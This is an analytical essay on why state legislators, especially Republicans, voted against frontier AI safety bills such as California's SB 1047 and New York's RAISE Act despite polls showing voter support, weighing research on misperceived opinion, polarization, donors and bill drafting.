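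| Policy | Republican candidates: actual support | Their estimate | Democratic candidates: actual support | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 42% | 85% | 53% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 31% | 58% | 44% |
| Same-sex marriage | 55% | 41% | 57% | 55% |
| Universal health care (2012) | 54% | 33% | 60% | 52% |
| Abolish all federal welfare programs (2012) | 8% | 38% | 11% | 26% |

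Across the seven issues in the 2014 survey, Republican politicians overestimated support for the conservative position by 20 points on average, and Democratic politicians by 9. The party difference also appeared in the states with the most professional legislatures, which include California and New York. Bad polling data can't explain the difference, because Republicans and Democrats running for the same seat also disagreed about their shared voters' views, so at least one side was wrong.

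Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group of voters. In 2008, Republicans were 41% more likely than Democrats to have contacted their member of Congress if the member was a Republican, but only 9% more likely if the member was a Democrat.

An error this large could affect votes on a bill like SB 1047. Suppose a district's voters are half Republican, a quarter Democratic and a quarter independent, and they support the bill at the rates AIPI found in July 2024 (44% of Republicans, 71% of Democrats and 51% of independents). Overall support is then 52.5%. A Republican member who underestimated this by 20 points would think that only about a third of voters were in favor, and could vote no believing that the district agreed.

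But nobody seems to have asked California legislators what they thought their voters wanted on SB 1047. And most of the 2014 issues had a conservative side that everyone had long recognized, while the conservative side on frontier AI was less clear.

Later research also finds that officials misjudge public opinion, but not always in the same direction. In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) found that politicians in four other countries also overestimated how right-wing their voters were on most issues. They found no support for the idea that politicians make this error because of who contacts them.

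Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found that unelected elites in the United States tend to assume the public shares their views, which psychologists call false consensus. *A Comment on "The People Think Waht I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their results: elites who strongly opposed a policy underestimated public support for it by about ten points, and those who strongly supported it overestimated support by about as much. In *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a Niskanen Center interview about the work, the host notes that it gives less support to the idea of an overall conservative bias.

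A general conservative bias could lead a Republican legislator with no strong view of SB 1047 to vote against it. False consensus could only reinforce a view the legislator already held, so it would not explain why so many Republican members disliked the bill in the first place.

Legislators also had polls that could have corrected their impressions of voters. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents changed how legislators voted. But the polls on SB 1047 contradicted each other, and a member who already opposed the bill could easily have believed the Chamber's figure of 28% support.

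Misperception of voters' views doesn't explain the New York votes well. Republicans in the state Senate supported the RAISE Act much more than Assembly Republicans did, and there is no obvious reason why senators would have understood their voters so much better.

### State policy more polarized than opinion

Officials' votes could also reflect a wider pattern in which state policy is more partisan than the state's voters. In 2012, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared policy with estimated opinion on 39 issues across the states. Policy responded strongly to opinion but matched majority opinion only about half the time. Party control and ideology had too much influence, so policy differed more between liberal and conservative states than their voters did.

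The economist John Matsusaka examined ten prominent issues in all 50 states and found that policy matched majority opinion in 59% of the 500 cases, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. This is consistent with the majority deciding 18% of the cases and coin flips deciding the rest, half of which would match anyway (0.18 + 0.82 / 2 = 0.59).

If the same pattern held for frontier AI, California and New York, both run by Democrats, should have ended up with stricter laws than most of their voters wanted. The opposite seems to have happened. Newsom vetoed a bill that a majority of Californians supported in every AIPI poll, and both states then settled on milder laws. California's policy departed from apparent majority opinion, but not because Democratic officials pushed it too far left.

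Research on legislators themselves fits better. The American Prospect reports that Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty combined candidates' questionnaire answers with their votes and found a wider gap between the parties in some state legislatures than in Congress. In a legislature that usually divides by party, a split on SB 1047 needs no special explanation. SB 53's final Senate vote looks like an ordinary party split, because it had the same tally as votes on several unrelated bills.

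This explanation partly restates the gap, though. Saying that Republican legislators opposed SB 1047 because they usually oppose Democratic bills doesn't explain why they do that when their voters are more divided. Low public attention may be part of the answer, because policy matches majority opinion more often on the issues voters follow most closely.

### Primary voters, donors and national leaders

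Legislators answer to several groups that are smaller than the general electorate and often further from the center. In a safe Republican district, for example, a member may worry more about losing to another Republican than to a Democrat.

The two states' election rules allow a rough test of whether pressure from primary voters explains the divide. California puts all legislative candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to the general election, so Republican legislators there also face Democratic and independent voters in the primary. In New York, only registered Republicans can vote in a Republican primary. Pressure from primary voters should therefore have made New York's Republican legislators less willing than California's to support a Democratic AI bill, but they were more willing. The bills and legislatures differ in other ways, so this result counts against the theory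 without ruling out an effect. AIPI didn't report Republican primary voters' views of SB 1047 separately.

Donors are a more plausible influence. In the Niskanen Center's *Is Democracy Declining in the American States*, the political scientist Jacob Grumbach discusses his finding that as state politics became more national, policy came to depend more on which party was in control, and that legislators followed activist donors over public opinion. It is unknown whether legislators did so on SB 1047. Finding out would require data on who funded the 17 Assembly Republicans and what those donors wanted.

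The influence of national Republican leaders doesn't easily explain the August 2024 vote. They had not yet begun their campaign against state AI laws, though the party had promised in its platform that summer to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave Republicans some reason to see AI rules as a Democratic cause. Elon Musk, a prominent Trump supporter, endorsed the bill two days before the vote. In Congress, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats were working together on a House AI task force, and NOTUS reports that all 24 supported the 85 recommendations the task force published that December.

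Congress became more divided later. For the NOTUS article, Anusha Mathur used public statements and bills to classify 256 members of Congress, then revised the results after asking members whether they agreed. By mid-2026, nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Mathur calls the method subjective, and members who are positive about AI may still support safety rules. Still, members of both parties told Mathur they disagreed about regulation, and Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".

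If state legislators were following national leaders, Republican support for AI bills should have fallen after House Republicans passed a ban on state AI laws in May 2025. Support for SB 53 probably did fall between the California Senate's two votes that year, though the bill changed a lot in between. But the RAISE Act still drew Republican support in New York's Senate a few weeks after the House vote. One Republican senator, Anthony Palumbo, cosponsored the bill, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. In February 2026, Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* reported that legislators from both parties were cooperating on state AI rules while Congress was gridlocked. State Republicans seem to have had some freedom to ignore national leaders on this issue.

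### What a poll question leaves out

Perhaps voters supported the aim of SB 1047, and legislators rejected a bill that served that aim badly. If so, the gap might not be a failure of representation. The explanations so far assume instead that voters supported the bill itself and that legislators went against their wishes.

There is a fairly strong case that officials divide more sharply because they examine the bills more closely than voters do. A poll respondent reads a paragraph and answers in seconds, and almost anyone would want companies to prevent a catastrophe if there were no downside. A legislator has to consider how courts would apply the bill's wording, which companies it would cover in five years, and whether a developer could be liable for what strangers did with its model. Legislators also hear from people who have studied these questions. According to CalChamber, opponents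 of SB 1047 included the senior Democrat on the House science committee and academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. Many voters would presumably have given their objections some weight if they had heard them.

SB 1047's history supports this view. Wiener amended the bill substantially in August 2024, after the July and early August polls, so even its author accepted that the earlier text could be improved. Republicans in AIPI's July poll liked most of the provisions better than the bill as a whole, and Republicans in YouGov's national poll supported the bill less after learning about the public computing center. That drop makes their initial support a poor guide to how they would vote after reading the whole bill.

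Legislators also have an old argument for using their own judgment. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up that judgment to follow their opinion would betray them. A legislator who thinks a bill will do harm can represent voters' interests by opposing it, even if most of them like its description.

Newsom's veto is the clearest example. He shared the bill's aim but wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. A poll about AI safety rules might well have counted someone with those views as a supporter.

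When Alex Bores defended the RAISE Act on the New York Assembly floor, Jake Blumencranz, a Republican, asked about its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, which would not have covered a plane crash that killed 87 people. Bores replied that existing law already handles liability after an accident, and that the bill was meant to make developers plan for the most extreme harms. Another Republican, Brian Maher, asked whether a company might be liable for sorting names in an Excel spreadsheet. Lester Chang, also a Republican, saw a risk of scams and theft but said, "I don't see deaths." These questions show what members worried about, but not how they voted.

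Legislators had more information than poll respondents, but some of it was wrong, including some claims about costs. Opponents warned about the effect on 9,000 startups, but *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill's text, points out that none of these startups would have had to do anything. Bores noted in the debate that one opposition memo had estimated compliance would take one full-time employee, a small expense for a company that spends over $100 million on computing power.

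In AIPI's September 2024 poll, 53% of Republicans supported SB 1047 even though the main question, which Dean Ball helped write, mentioned the new state board and the objection about open-source AI. This is the best available evidence against the claim that voters supported the bill only because nobody told them about its problems.

AIPI then gave respondents more of the critics' case. They read that laws should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government, and later that SB 1047's "vague language" could hurt startups. Republicans still sided with the bill's supporters both times, by 46% to 35% and then by 47% to 38%. When asked which worried them more, 54% of all respondents chose bad actors using AI and 31% chose power concentrating in big technology companies.

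If the 17 Assembly Republicans had split in the same proportion as Republican voters who took a side on the 46–35 question, about ten would have voted for the bill, but only two did. The 46% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, but even 39% support would mean six or seven votes. Hearing the main objections therefore doesn't seem to make Republican voters nearly as opposed to the bill as Republican legislators were.

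Respondents read one sentence about vague language, which is very different from finding the vague clause and working out its consequences. They saw no estimate of compliance costs and had little means of judging whether the critics were right. The poll makes it unlikely that support depended on hiding the objections, but it can't show whether the bill was well drafted or what voters would think after a week of study.

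A bigger problem for this explanation is that members of both parties voted on the same text. Among Assembly members who voted, 9 of 11 Republicans opposed SB 1047, but only 7 of 53 Democrats did. If drafting flaws alone had decided the votes, the parties should have voted more similarly. Republicans could have cared more about compliance costs or trusted the state less to interpret vague terms, but then their general view of regulation would explain much of the gap, even though the flaws may justify a vote against the bill.

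### Explaining the Democratic opponents

Concerns about the bill's text explain Democratic opposition much better, because they don't depend on party. Newsom gave them as his reason, and his signing of SB 53 a year later is consistent with that. It is also consistent with his wanting a law that the industry would accept.

Organized interests could explain some Democratic opposition too. The American Prospect looked at the 20 largest career contributors to each of Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, the three Silicon Valley representatives who signed the letter against SB 1047. Leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees had given the three more than $2.7 million, and software companies whose industry groups opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. These contributions made up nearly half of the money from the top contributors, but a smaller share of everything the three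 had raised.

These donations are weak evidence that money changed anyone's position. Technology companies employ many people in those districts, so their representatives would probably receive such donations and care about the industry whatever they thought of SB 1047. A member who protects a major local employer may also be representing constituents. According to the article, the letter echoed technology lobbyists' arguments, but legislators can repeat an argument because they find it convincing.

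Lofgren's position may also reflect a general opposition to regulating large technology companies, since The American Prospect describes her as a leading opponent of bills that would do so. That view is less common among Democrats, so it can't explain the positions of many of the others.

Misjudging public opinion probably doesn't explain most Democratic officials' positions. In a district that is half Democratic, a quarter Republican and a quarter independent, AIPI's July figures imply 59% support for SB 1047. A Democratic official who underestimated support by 9 points, the average error for Democrats, would still have put it at about 50%, with many of the rest undecided. Members from heavily Democratic areas like San Francisco who opposed the bill would have had to underestimate support by much more to believe their voters opposed it too.

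Party leadership explains little on the Democratic side either. Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed the bill on 16 August 2024, but 46 of the 62 Assembly Democrats voted for it twelve days later. Wiener had announced his main amendments the day before her statement, yet KQED reported that she still objected after the Assembly vote. Either the amendments did not fix the problems she saw, or the drafting was not her main concern.
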